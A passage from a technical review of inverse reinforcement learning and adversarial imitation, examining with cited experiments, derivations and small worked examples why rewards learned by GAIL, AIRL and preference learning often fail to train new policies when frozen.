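PointMaze is a small task, and the problem could be peculiar to it. Sapora and colleagues ran the test on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics benchmark: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. Their baseline was GAIL with later improvements, such as a penalty on the discriminator's gradients and learning rates that decay during training. It learned from 100 trajectories of an expert trained with PPO for 50 million steps. They then trained new policies with PPO on the final reward, using five seeds.

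On Ant, the new policies ended with a negative ground-truth return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well short of the expert. Sapora and colleagues present these results as learning curves, so the gap is harder to quantify than in PointMaze.

The discriminator in these experiments took only states as input, not actions. Leaving out actions is a common way to make a reward depend less on the setting where it was learned, but here it wasn't enough to make training a new policy work even in the original setting.

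The failure comes from the reward, not from a weak optimizer. PPO trained the experts on the ground-truth reward in the same environments. Given enough training time, it also did much better on a reward from a modified version of the procedure.

It is less clear whether the baseline's reward was wrong or only hard to learn from. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the policies may be stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes them worse and more training doesn't help. But they also measured the correlation between the recovered reward and the true one on the states that the learner policy visited. For the baseline it was −0.018, with a standard error of 0.09, so the recovered reward carried essentially no information about the true reward. The modified procedure, with five learner policies and five discriminators, reached 0.67. With a larger reward network, the baseline's correlation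 stayed slightly below zero.

These correlations are weaker evidence than EPIC distances because they compare the raw rewards without removing shaping, and shaping can lower the correlation even when the learned reward is good. Still, a correlation of zero together with a policy that scores below zero on Ant is hard to reconcile with a reward that is right but slow to learn from.

Using GAIL also limits the result, because its discriminator was not designed to produce a reusable reward. AIRL, which was designed to recover one, failed the same test in PointMaze.

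### A robot arm with half of the reward given

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) makes the learning problem much easier by splitting the reward into a known part for completing the task and an unknown part for how the robot arm should behave while doing so. Only the unknown part has to be learned from the demonstrations. The tasks come from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a drawer or reaching past a wall.

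They wrote two versions of this unknown part. One asks the arm's gripper to move at a target speed,

$$r(s,a,s') = -C\,\big|\,\lVert \ell(s') - \ell(s) \rVert - v_{\text{target}}\,\big|,$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the gripper's position, $C$ is a constant, and the target is 0.8. The other asks for actions of a target size: the absolute values of the action's components should add up to 3. Neither reward depends on the task, and both fit on one line.

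For each version, they trained an expert on the full reward and recorded 60,000 trajectories. They then ran a form of AIRL whose discriminator adds the known task reward to the learned function $f$, so $f$ only needs to account for the rest. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the return plus a bonus for randomness, and repeated each experiment five times.

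The learner policy reached the target speed and the target action size. A new policy, trained on the task reward plus the frozen $f$, reached neither, although the task and the target's location were the same. Glazer and colleagues got similar results in two other tasks. Every policy completed its main task 100% of the time, so success rates alone would not have shown the problem.

This design rules out a weak optimizer as the explanation, because SAC learned both the task and the behavior when it had the true reward. A reward that is hard to optimize is also an unlikely explanation, at least for action size, because the policy can satisfy that reward at every step by choosing a larger or smaller action, without planning ahead or exploring. The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one, compared with 0.88 for a reward learned from several tasks at once.

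A slight difference in the training objective could matter. While the reward and the learner policy train together, the algorithm multiplies the learned part of the reward by a weight that grows with the task reward, to keep a half-trained $f$ from disrupting the task. New policies instead optimize the plain sum of the two parts. This probably isn't the main cause, since the rewards learned from several tasks did train new policies under the plain sum.

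### Rewards learned from preferences

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports the same failure in rewards learned from preferences rather than demonstrations. In preference learning, a policy acts in the environment, a labeler picks the better of two short recordings of its behavior, and a reward network learns to predict the labeler's choices. The policy then trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. The labeler in this study was a program that favored the recording with the higher total ground-truth reward, but chose with some randomness. When the totals differed by 1, it picked the higher one about 73% of the time.

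Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. They always collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds and varied only how long the learner policy trained between rounds. It trained for 20,000 steps per round when the total was one million steps, and for 160,000 when the total was eight million. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, for 50 retraining runs.

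More training made the learner policy better and the new policies worse. The learner and the new policies used the same algorithm (SAC) with the same settings, so the optimizer can't account for the opposite trends.

McKinney and colleagues looked at the recordings that the labeler had compared. With the large budget, the learner policy was already good when most comparisons took place, so nearly all of the recordings had high true rewards. With the small budget, the recordings covered the full range from bad to good. The researchers hypothesize that a reward network trained mostly on good behavior learns little about bad behavior, or about how to get from bad to good. A new policy begins with bad behavior, so it would get poor guidance from the start.

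A second experiment tested whether these rewards were wrong or only hard to learn from, which HalfCheetah can't show. It used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms and a narrow gap between them, and the agent had to stay in the inside room. The grid is small enough that McKinney and colleagues could directly compute the best policy for the learned reward plus a small bonus for randomness. This requires no trial-and-error training, so any failure must come from the reward.

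The experiment used 20 seeds. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the learner policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The learner policy had spent most of its time inside, so the data hardly constrained the reward for the outside room, and the network sometimes assigned very high rewards there by accident. An optimal policy goes wherever the reward is highest, even if that reward is accidental. Averaging five reward networks made these accidental rewards smaller, and every new policy did at least as well as its learner policy. The learner policy's score barely changed, so the improvement could not be seen from that score alone.

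The effect isn't universal. In another grid experiment, with a single 10-by-10 room and a goal in one corner, training the learner policy for longer did not hurt the new policies, which scored slightly higher than the learner policies. The EPIC distance from the ground truth did grow after 400,000 steps, so the reward was getting worse in ways that didn't affect the best policy. McKinney and colleagues point out that in such a small environment the learner policy can find the optimal policy for each version of the reward. This puts it in the same position as a new policy, as in older algorithms that solved the whole policy problem after every reward update.

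Preferences can also yield a usable reward in a continuous task. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues learned a reward from preferences, and new policies trained on it scored −5.57, close to the ground truth's −5.19. They drew their recordings from a fixed distribution they had chosen, so no learner policy narrowed the data during training. This fits the explanation from HalfCheetah, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

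*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested for the problem that McKinney and colleagues had described. Its method uses feedback to correct an imperfect reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when a new policy trained for many more steps than the method had used while correcting the reward. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps. That may work in practice, but it means the reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimization, which is a weaker property than having the right optimal policy.

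### Results that point the other way

The clearest contrary result comes from real ships. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages of 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into about 14,000 hexagonal cells, and at each step a ship stays in its cell or moves to a neighboring one. One model was a variant of AIRL that uses the discriminator's raw output as the reward. Another, PEMIRL, extends it with a code for each ship, meant to capture that ship's preferences.

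The researchers froze each reward and trained a new PPO policy on it, with three seeds. The new policies reached their destinations on 59.1% of unseen trips with the AIRL reward and 59.2% with the PEMIRL reward. Training on a frozen GAIL discriminator worked about as well, at 61.7%, while moving at random reached the destination 8.9% of the time. The PEMIRL reward was usable even though the policy trained together with it reached the destination on only 4.2% of trips.

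Reaching the destination is an easy test, though. The inputs to the reward include features that describe where the ship is relative to its goal, so even a crude reward can push a policy in roughly the right direction. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated complete routes from the learned rewards, those from AIRL and PEMIRL were 12 to 14 times too long. When they computed AIRL routes with the exact planner that they used for a simple linear reward, the routes strayed up to 947 km from the real ones, compared with 45.6 km for the linear reward. Nobody knows the true reward of a ship's captain, so the experiment can't measure how close any of the learned rewards came to it.

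Other positive results come from methods that differ from the standard adversarial loop. *f-IRL* (2020) learned a stationary reward, which is a fixed reward on which a policy can be trained from scratch to reproduce the demonstrated behavior, and used it to train policies for related tasks. *IQ-Learn* (2021) learns $Q$ values from the demonstrations and computes the reward from those values. On Hopper, its rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards, far above the correlations in the MuJoCo and Meta-world experiments. However, the correlation depends on which transitions are included, and it doesn't test whether a new policy can be trained on the reward.

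*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the learner policy. The method first fits a diffusion model to the demonstrations. This network turns random noise into an action through many small corrections, and in doing so learns in which direction to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. In the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the policy is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and $V(s)$ does not depend on the action, so $Q$ also increases in this direction. The method fits a $Q$ function to these directions, estimates $V$ from it, and subtracts the discounted value of the next state from $Q$ to get the reward.

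The directions do not fully determine $Q$, because adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves them unchanged. This is the shaping ambiguity again, and the method needs a separate stage to choose the missing function. Chen and colleagues report that the recovered rewards can train policies in a maze and a simulated kitchen, and that they match or beat those of other inverse methods. A method like this has no learner policy whose score could stand in for the reward's quality, so the reward has to be tested by training a new policy on it.

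### What an imitation score implies about the reward

The last column of the table below gives the range of EPIC distances over the three sets of transitions, or the plain correlation where the researchers computed that instead.

| Source | Task and learned reward | Learner policy | New policy on the frozen reward | Learned reward compared with the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | PointMaze, ground truth itself | – | −5.19 | – |
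| Gleave and colleagues | PointMaze, fitted to true labels | – | −5.47 | distance 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Gleave and colleagues | PointMaze, preferences | – | −5.57 | distance 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Gleave and colleagues | PointMaze, state-only AIRL | −5.43 | −27.3 | distance 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Gleave and colleagues | PointMaze, state-action AIRL | −5.05 | −30.7 | distance 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Sapora and colleagues | Four MuJoCo robots, GAIL on states only | – | Below zero on Ant, stalls on the others | correlation −0.02 |
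| Glazer and colleagues | Meta-world, speed and action size | Reaches both targets | Misses both targets | correlation 0.18 (speed) |
| McKinney and colleagues | HalfCheetah, preferences | Better with more training | Worse with more training | – |
| Vaidheeswaran and colleagues | Arctic shipping, PEMIRL | Reaches 4.2% of goals | Reaches 59.2% of goals | no ground truth |

The learner policy's score is a poor guide to the quality of the reward, and over-optimism is only one reason. In PointMaze, the state-action version of AIRL had the better learner policy but the worse reward. In HalfCheetah, extra training improved the learner policy but made the reward worse. In the Arctic, judging PEMIRL by its learner policy would have meant discarding a reward that could train a far better policy.

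Imitation scores alone therefore support the claim that a method imitates well, which is all Ho and Ermon wanted from GAIL. They give almost no evidence that the method recovered the demonstrator's reward, or that the reward could be used to train a different robot or a larger network. McKinney and colleagues argue that people who keep the learner policy and discard the reward have at most used "a preference-based policy learning technique", in which the reward serves as a training aid. The reward in adversarial imitation is also just a training aid when it fails the retraining test.

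The number of retraining runs matters less than how they are divided among learned rewards. The nine seeds in PointMaze are policies trained on one reward, so they provide a lot of evidence about that reward but little about what AIRL would learn on another run. The HalfCheetah design, with five new policies for each of ten rewards, can distinguish bad rewards from unlucky training. The glucose result is a reason to train some of the new policies for much longer than the learner policy, since a reward that passes the test at one training length can fail at another.

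## Why does the reward follow the learner's current policy?

In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's. The classifier's optimal output for an action depends on how often the learner takes that action, so the reward changes as the learner's policy changes. By the end of training, the learner behaves almost the same way as the demonstrator, so the classifier's output is of little use for training a new policy.

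### The best possible discriminator

Let $\rho(s,a)$ be a policy's state-action frequency, meaning the share of its steps on which it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Write $\rho_E$ for the demonstrator's frequencies and $\rho_\pi$ for the learner's. With AIRL's labels, where values of $D$ near 1 mean "probably the demonstrator", the discriminator's training maximizes

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

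If the network is flexible enough to output any number for each state-action pair, we can maximize each term of the sum separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho_E/D = \rho_\pi/(1-D)$, so the best discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

A pair that makes up 6% of the demonstrator's steps and 2% of the learner's gets $D^*=0.75$. Putting $D^*$ into the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ gives

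$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

which is $\log 3 = 1.10$ for this pair. The ground-truth reward affects this formula only through the demonstrator's behavior. The reward is positive for whatever the learner does too rarely and negative for whatever it does too often, and it is zero everywhere once the two policies match. GAIL's own reward works out to $\log(1+\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. It puts actions in the same order and settles at $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every action.

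### One state and two actions

Suppose there is a single state with two actions, L and R, and the demonstrator chooses L 80% of the time. The best discriminator's reward depends on the learner as follows:

| Learner's choice of L | Reward for L | Reward for R | A new policy's choice of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 80% |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | −0.12 | 0.69 | 31% |

The last column shows a new policy trained on the frozen reward with the maximum-entropy randomness bonus. Without the bonus, the new policy would always choose L in the top row and R in the bottom row. In the middle row, neither choice would be better.

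The demonstrator is the same in all three rows, yet the order of the two actions reverses. The reversal is useful while the reward and the learner train together, because it pushes a learner that has overshot back towards 80%. The most useful reward to freeze is the one from the 50% learner, which is the worst imitator of the three. (It gives exactly 80% only because a uniformly random learner divides both of the demonstrator's frequencies by the same number.)

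Imitation can go wrong without these reversals. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) discuss SQIL, an imitation method with a fixed reward of 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for the learner's own. They note that SQIL needs early stopping, and its learner's performance collapsed in their tests on simulated robots. Their related method, AdRIL, updates the reward as the learner's behavior changes, and it did not collapse in the same tests. Updating the reward this way can therefore help train the learner but make the final reward unsuitable for training another one.

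### How closely real discriminators follow the formula

In practice, the discriminator doesn't reach $D^*$ at every round. GAIL takes one gradient step per policy update, so the discriminator's output lags behind the ideal and still partly reflects earlier policies. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a discriminator on the reasoning of language models, treats this lag as a problem because it makes the reward noisy. Its method takes several discriminator steps per policy update to reduce this lag, which by the formula should also tie the reward more closely to the current policy. However, the method also trains the discriminator on stored samples from earlier rounds, which has the opposite effect.

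Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) showed this dependence on the learner in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, using a simple task in which an agent has to pass through an L-shaped maze. They picked one state and plotted the reward for every state reachable from it at different points in training. The adversarial reward changed as the learner's behavior changed. Their own reward stayed constant, as it had to, because they fit it to the demonstrations before training any policy. This is one small example, chosen to motivate their method, but it agrees with the derivation.

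The formula also causes a problem at the start of training. If the learner does nothing that the demonstrator does, then $\rho_E$ is zero for everything the learner tries and the log ratio is minus infinity. A real network outputs a uniformly low number instead. Diwan and colleagues point out that such a perfect discriminator gives the policy a constant reward, which doesn't indicate how to improve. The reward is therefore most informative when the two policies overlap but still differ, and that phase is over by the time training ends.

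Training the discriminator against the current policy remains common. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) builds on Adversarial Motion Priors, a GAIL-like method for making simulated characters move in a natural style. Its base discriminator keeps learning, while the policy trains, to output 1 for reference motions and 0 for the current policy's motions.

### Accumulated corrections and current ones

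The maximum-entropy algorithm also compares the demonstrator with the current policy, so the comparison alone can't explain the problem. But the maximum-entropy algorithm adds the difference in frequencies to the existing reward, while an ideal discriminator replaces the old reward with the new log ratio.

In the two-action example, the reward starts at 0 for both actions, so the maximum-entropy policy is 50/50. The demonstrator chooses L 80% of the time, 30 percentage points more often than the policy. With a step size of 1, the first update sets the rewards to 0.30 for L and −0.30 for R. The policy trained on these rewards chooses L 65% of the time, so the next correction to L's reward is 0.15, and the one after that is 0.09. The corrections shrink to zero as the policy approaches 80%, but the reward is their sum, which approaches 0.69 for L and −0.69 for R. A new maximum-entropy policy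 trained on this final reward also chooses L 80% of the time.

At the same point, the ideal discriminator's reward is zero for both actions, because it contains only the latest correction. *f-IRL* similarly distinguishes two families of methods. In one, the optimal policy depends on the current reward, so training on the final reward reproduces the final policy. In the other, which includes GAIL, the optimal reward depends on the current policy, so the methods are not guaranteed to recover a reward.

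*f-IRL* shows that a discriminator can be useful for reward learning if its output is used only to correct the reward. The method trains a discriminator to estimate $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ and uses the estimate to update a separate reward network. New policies trained on the resulting rewards reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots.

### AIRL removes part of the dependence

AIRL's discriminator has the learner's action probabilities built in, and this cancels some of the effect. At the optimum,

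$$\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

A state-action frequency is the product of a state frequency $d(s)$ and an action probability, so $\rho_\pi(s,a)=d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ and $\rho_E(s,a)=d_E(s)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)$. Substituting these and taking logarithms gives

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}.$$

The learner's action probabilities no longer appear in $f$. The two-action example has only one state, so the second term is zero and $f$ is −0.22 for L and −1.61 for R, whatever the learner's policy. A maximum-entropy policy trained on this $f$ chooses L 80% of the time, as it should.

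With more than one state, the second term remains. It adds a bonus in states that the learner visits less often than the demonstrator and a penalty in states that it visits more often. Unlike potential-based shaping, this term can change the optimal policy, because the agent collects the bonus on every step it spends in the state and doesn't lose it on leaving.

For example, suppose a robot can move to either of two cells, a dock or a hallway, at each step. The demonstrator chooses the dock 80% of the time from either cell, so it spends 80% of its steps there. The table gives the optimal $f$ for three learners, each of which also has the same probability of choosing the dock from either cell. The last column describes a new policy trained on the frozen $f$ with the randomness bonus and a discount of 0.9.

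| Learner's steps in the dock | Stay in dock | Leave dock | Hallway to dock | Stay in hallway | New policy's choice of the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.14 | −1.14 | −2.53 | 93% |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| 98% | −0.43 | −1.81 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 30% |

Only the learner that matches the demonstrator gives the right answer. The 98% learner enters the hallway so rarely that $f$ there includes a bonus of $\log(0.20/0.02)=2.30$. This bonus pushes the learner back towards 80%, but a new policy spends most of its time collecting it.

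The appendix of *f-IRL* makes the same point in general terms: if AIRL's discriminator converges for the current learner, then $f$ is a function of that learner and can't be a stationary reward. (The equation there gives the expression for $f$ where it should be for $e^f$, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Fu and colleagues derive $f=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ at the global optimum, where the learner's policy is identical to the expert's. In their imitation experiments, the learner didn't always match the expert. On the four-legged Ant, the AIRL learner's return was 1,239 and the expert's was 1,538, so the two must still have behaved differently. Even when the policies match perfectly, $f$ is the advantage under the original dynamics, which causes other problems when the environment changes.

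AIRL's link to the maximum-entropy model has a similar weakness. The maximum-entropy gradient needs samples from the best policy for the current reward. AIRL's derivation uses samples from the current learner instead, which is valid once the learner has fully optimized that reward. In practice, the learner takes a small step and the reward changes again. *f-IRL* concludes that AIRL's gradient matches the maximum-entropy gradient only at the global optimum, and that AIRL may be following a biased objective before then.

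### Rewards in states that the learner no longer visits

The formulas so far apply only to states that at least one of the two policies visits. If neither policy visits a state, both frequencies are zero and the ratio is undefined. The training objective doesn't include these states, so the network's output there depends on its initial weights, earlier training and how it generalizes from other states.

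Some of these are states that the learner visited earlier in training. The discriminator learned then to give them a low reward, so the learner stopped visiting them. But a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so later updates for other states can overwrite that low reward. A table with one reward per state would keep the old value.

Fu and colleagues described this problem in an appendix to the paper that introduced AIRL. They wrote that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, and that final rewards are "difficult to optimize from scratch, as they overfit to samples from the current iteration". To reduce the effect, they trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

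The wider sample replaces $\rho_\pi$ in the formula with an average over the last 20 learners. This helps only if those learners behaved differently from one another. Late in training, they may all behave much like the demonstrator, and the discriminator would then get no examples of a beginner's behavior. The window is also short by later standards. Sapora and colleagues list 2,441 reward updates per training run, so 20 iterations would cover less than 1% of such a run.

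Sapora and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may give an unusually high value to a state the policy has not visited. While the reward and the learner train together, this error tends to correct itself because the learner finds the high reward and goes to that state, the discriminator receives samples from it, and the reward falls. Once the reward is frozen, a new policy finds the same error and nothing corrects it.

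Accidental high rewards, such as the reward of 2 per step in cell 1 of the corridor, are the main danger. An accidental low reward in a remote state usually does little harm to a new policy.

*ASE* (2022) offers some indirect support from character animation. It first trains a low-level policy that can produce many natural-looking movements, together with a discriminator, then freezes both. A new high-level policy learns to select movements for the low-level policy to carry out, with part of its reward coming from the frozen discriminator. In earlier work, policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploited its quirks and moved unnaturally. This largely stopped in *ASE* because the low-level policy restricted what the character could do. The discriminator's errors outside the region where it was accurate matter much less if the new policy can't leave that region. The approach works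 only when a suitable low-level policy exists and the new task uses the same body.

### Imitation as a game

The explanations above concern what the discriminator learns at a given moment. There is also a reason to doubt the last reward in a long sequence, even if every update along the way is sensible. Sapora and colleagues write imitation as a game between two players:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{f}\; J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f).$$

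$J(\pi,f)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $f$, so the expression is the demonstrator's return minus the learner's. One player chooses the reward to make this margin large, and the other chooses the policy to make it small. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

Swamy and colleagues use this view to bound how far the learner's true return can fall below the demonstrator's. If each episode has $T$ steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner is within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium, the gap is at most $2\epsilon T$, or 20 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 1,000 steps. The bound holds because the learner falls only slightly short of the demonstrator under every reward the other player could choose, including the true one. The proof does not rely on the last reward the algorithm used.

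Their procedures for finding the equilibrium use a no-regret algorithm for one of the players. The algorithm updates its choice each round so that its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. The theorem guarantees a near-equilibrium strategy for the policy player but not a near-equilibrium reward. Such guarantees often apply to the average over all rounds, and the final round can be quite different.

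In the two-action example, let the reward be $x$ for L and $-x$ for R, and let $p$ be the learner's probability of choosing L. The demonstrator's margin is $(1.6-2p)\,x$, so the reward player raises $x$ while $p$ is below 0.8 and lowers it while $p$ is above 0.8. Without a randomness bonus, the policy player raises $p$ while $x$ is positive and lowers it while $x$ is negative.

Suppose training starts at $p=0.7$ and $x=0$, and both players take very small steps of equal size. The reward $x$ for L rises, and the learner moves towards L. When $p$ passes 0.8, $x$ is still positive but begins to fall, and by the time it turns negative, $p$ has reached 0.9. The two values keep circling, with $p$ between 0.7 and 0.9 and $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1. On average the learner chooses L 80% of the time, as the demonstrator does. But if training stops when $p$ passes 0.8 on its way down, the learner matches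 the demonstrator exactly while $x$ is −0.1. A new policy trained on that reward, also without the bonus, always chooses R.

Averaging the rewards wouldn't help here, because they average to zero. Adding the maximum-entropy bonus damps the swings, and the two players settle at $p=0.8$ and $x=0.69$, the same reward that the accumulated corrections gave. Swamy and colleagues use a similar bonus for a related reason. When one player computes a complete best response in each round, the policy can shift rapidly as the reward changes, and the bonus makes it possible to extract a single good policy. Under the game argument, then, the last reward can still be good, but a good learner is not enough reason to expect it.

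The older methods, which solve the policy problem fully for each reward, largely avoid this problem. Both papers call them dual methods and classify GAIL as a primal method. Sapora and colleagues define a primal method as one in which both players take small steps, whereas Swamy and colleagues define it as one in which the policy takes small steps and the reward is a best response to it. The second definition therefore includes the reward's dependence on the learner.

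The amount of policy training may matter less than this division suggests. The arm-reaching experiments in *f-IRL* trained the policy for only 10 episodes per reward update, starting from the previous policy's weights. Yet the method's results on the walking robots show that rewards from this kind of algorithm can train new policies. The accumulation of reward corrections could largely explain this, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of policy training.

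### Which causes have experiments tested?

It follows mathematically that the ideal reward depends on the current learner, but we need experiments to tell how much of the failure this dependence accounts for in a real network. Sapora and colleagues come closest to answering this with an ablation study on the simulated Ant. They switched parts of their method on and off and scored each version by the correlation between the recovered reward and the true one.

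In a test of forgetting, samples from all past learners were kept instead of only the latest learner's. With five learner policies, this raised the baseline's correlation from 0.14 to 0.43. The gain is much larger than the standard errors of about 0.02, but it doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting, because keeping old samples also changes what the ideal discriminator computes. In the two-action example, if all the learners so far chose L 70% of the time on average, the best reward is 0.13 for L and −0.41 for R, even when the current learner matches the demonstrator. This reward ranks the actions correctly, and a network with perfect memory would benefit just as much from the old samples.

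They also suspected that the learner settles on one way of behaving too early, so the discriminator overfits to a narrow set of states. Periodically restarting the learner from random weights raised the baseline's correlation from 0.14 to 0.63, the largest gain from any single change. Because restarts repeatedly expose the discriminator to a beginner's behavior, this gain supports the idea that the reward is missing information about beginners. But restarts also make the procedure more like a dual method, as Sapora and colleagues point out, so the gain fits the game explanation equally well.

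The evidence on unvisited states is weaker for adversarial methods. Sapora and colleagues average several discriminators to reduce accidentally high values, but they measured correlation on the states that the learner visited, where this problem doesn't arise. By their description, they kept all five discriminators when comparing one learner with five, so the comparison tests the variety of learners, not the averaging. The best test is McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid experiment on learning from preferences. An exact solver's policy went to the states with accidentally high rewards, and averaging five networks fixed the problem. The same mechanism should apply to adversarial imitation, since a frozen network is equally unconstrained on unvisited states, but their experiment had no discriminator.

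These studies did not measure whether the reward cycles during training. Diwan and colleagues found that a policy trained with Adversarial Motion Priors learned a stylized walk, but its performance fluctuated substantially and had degraded at 16 million training samples. The game view predicts such fluctuation, but an unstable discriminator or a poorly tuned optimizer could also cause it. A direct test would be to freeze the reward at many points late in one training run, train new policies on each frozen reward, and check whether their quality rises and falls while the original learner's score stays high.

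## What does the reward absorb from the training environment?

Better training could remove much of the reward's dependence on the learner policy. Even if it removes all of that dependence, so that AIRL converges, the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, and the discriminator is optimal, a reward network that takes the state and action as inputs still learns a reward tied to the dynamics of the training environment. A new policy trained on this reward will behave correctly in that environment but may behave badly elsewhere.

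### What perfect training returns

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, AIRL's $f(s,a)$ equals $\log \pi_E(a\mid s)$, which is the demonstrator's advantage in the maximum-entropy model. Written out, it is

$$f(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s).$$

This is the ground-truth reward shaped by the value function. Fu and colleagues call it "heavily entangled". They define a reward as disentangled over a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the ground truth under all of them. An entangled reward gives the right policy only under the dynamics it was learned in.

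Splitting $f$ into a reward term and a shaping term does not solve the problem if the reward term takes the action as an input. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, the two terms must still add up to the same advantage, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that $\log \pi_E$ is a trivial estimate of the reward. It fits the demonstrator's behavior perfectly but requires no inverse reinforcement learning. In a small environment, one could compute it by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action.

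It also adds nothing to the copied policy. Suppose we train a new maximum-entropy policy on $f$ in an environment with any dynamics. In each state, the values of $\exp f$ are the demonstrator's action probabilities, so they sum to 1, and the logarithm of that sum is 0. A soft value of 0 in every state therefore solves the soft Bellman equations whatever the dynamics, because every next state is worth 0. The new policy is $\exp f$, the same as the demonstrator's.

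In the training environment, that policy is the right one. Elsewhere, this reward is no better than behavioral cloning.

### A three-state example

An agent starts in state S. Action 1 takes it to state G, where it stays forever and gets a reward of 1 per step. Action 2 takes it to state X, where it stays forever and gets 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values of G, X and S are 10, 0 and 9. (These numbers leave out the randomness bonus, which would change them by about 0.0001.)

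| Reward | Action 1 in S | Action 2 in S | Each step in G | Each step in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards make action 1 the best choice. But the advantage gives G and X the same reward, and G's higher reward affects only the penalty for choosing action 2 in S.

If the effects of the two actions are swapped, so that action 1 leads to X and action 2 leads to G, the advantage still gives 0 for action 1 and −9 for action 2. A new policy trained on it chooses action 1, ends up in X and earns 0, although action 2 would have earned 9. Fu and colleagues use a similar example in which the agent returns to the starting state after every visit, so the mistake repeats and the loss grows without limit.

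This does not contradict the theorem that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, because that theorem applies only when shaping uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. A network that takes only the state and action as inputs has to use the state that the action led to during training. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, suggest that the network can learn to predict this next state internally.

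If the penalty of 9 were for arriving in X rather than for choosing action 2, the reward would still work after the swap. Adding the next state to the inputs makes such a reward possible but does not guarantee it. Action 2 and arrival in X always occur together during training, so the data don't determine which one the network will penalize.

Let $d$ be the difference between the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in S, and let $v$ be the discounted difference between the values of G and X. The demonstrator's choices determine only the sum, $d+v=9$, which both the ground truth ($d=0$, $v=9$) and the advantage ($d=9$, $v=0$) satisfy. If the reward must depend only on the state, then $d=0$ and the ambiguity disappears.

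Demonstrations from the swapped environment would also resolve the ambiguity. The demonstrator there prefers action 2 by the same margin, so $d-v=-9$. Together, the two equations give $d=0$ and $v=9$, which means the reward per step is 1 higher in G than in X.

### Random problems with 16 states

Fu and colleagues tested the effect in randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent always started in state 1 and received a reward of 1 whenever it took an action in state 0. The researchers represented the reward as a table instead of a neural network and computed the policies with soft value iteration, an exact method. Poor exploration and forgetting therefore can't explain the results.

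The learned reward matched the ground truth up to a constant when it depended only on the state, but it was a shaped advantage when it also depended on the action.

The researchers then drew new transition probabilities and computed new policies for both rewards. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy for the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions uniformly at random. This is roughly what the derivation predicts, since there is no reason to expect a policy that repeats the demonstrator's old choices to do well when those actions have new, unrelated effects.

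The test was severe because all the transition probabilities changed at once. After a more moderate change, an entangled reward can still lead to the right choice. In the three-state example, suppose instead that action 1 sometimes leads to X, and action 2 leads to G as often as action 1 leads to X. Action 1 remains the right choice as long as it leads to G more than half the time.

### How different do the environments have to be?

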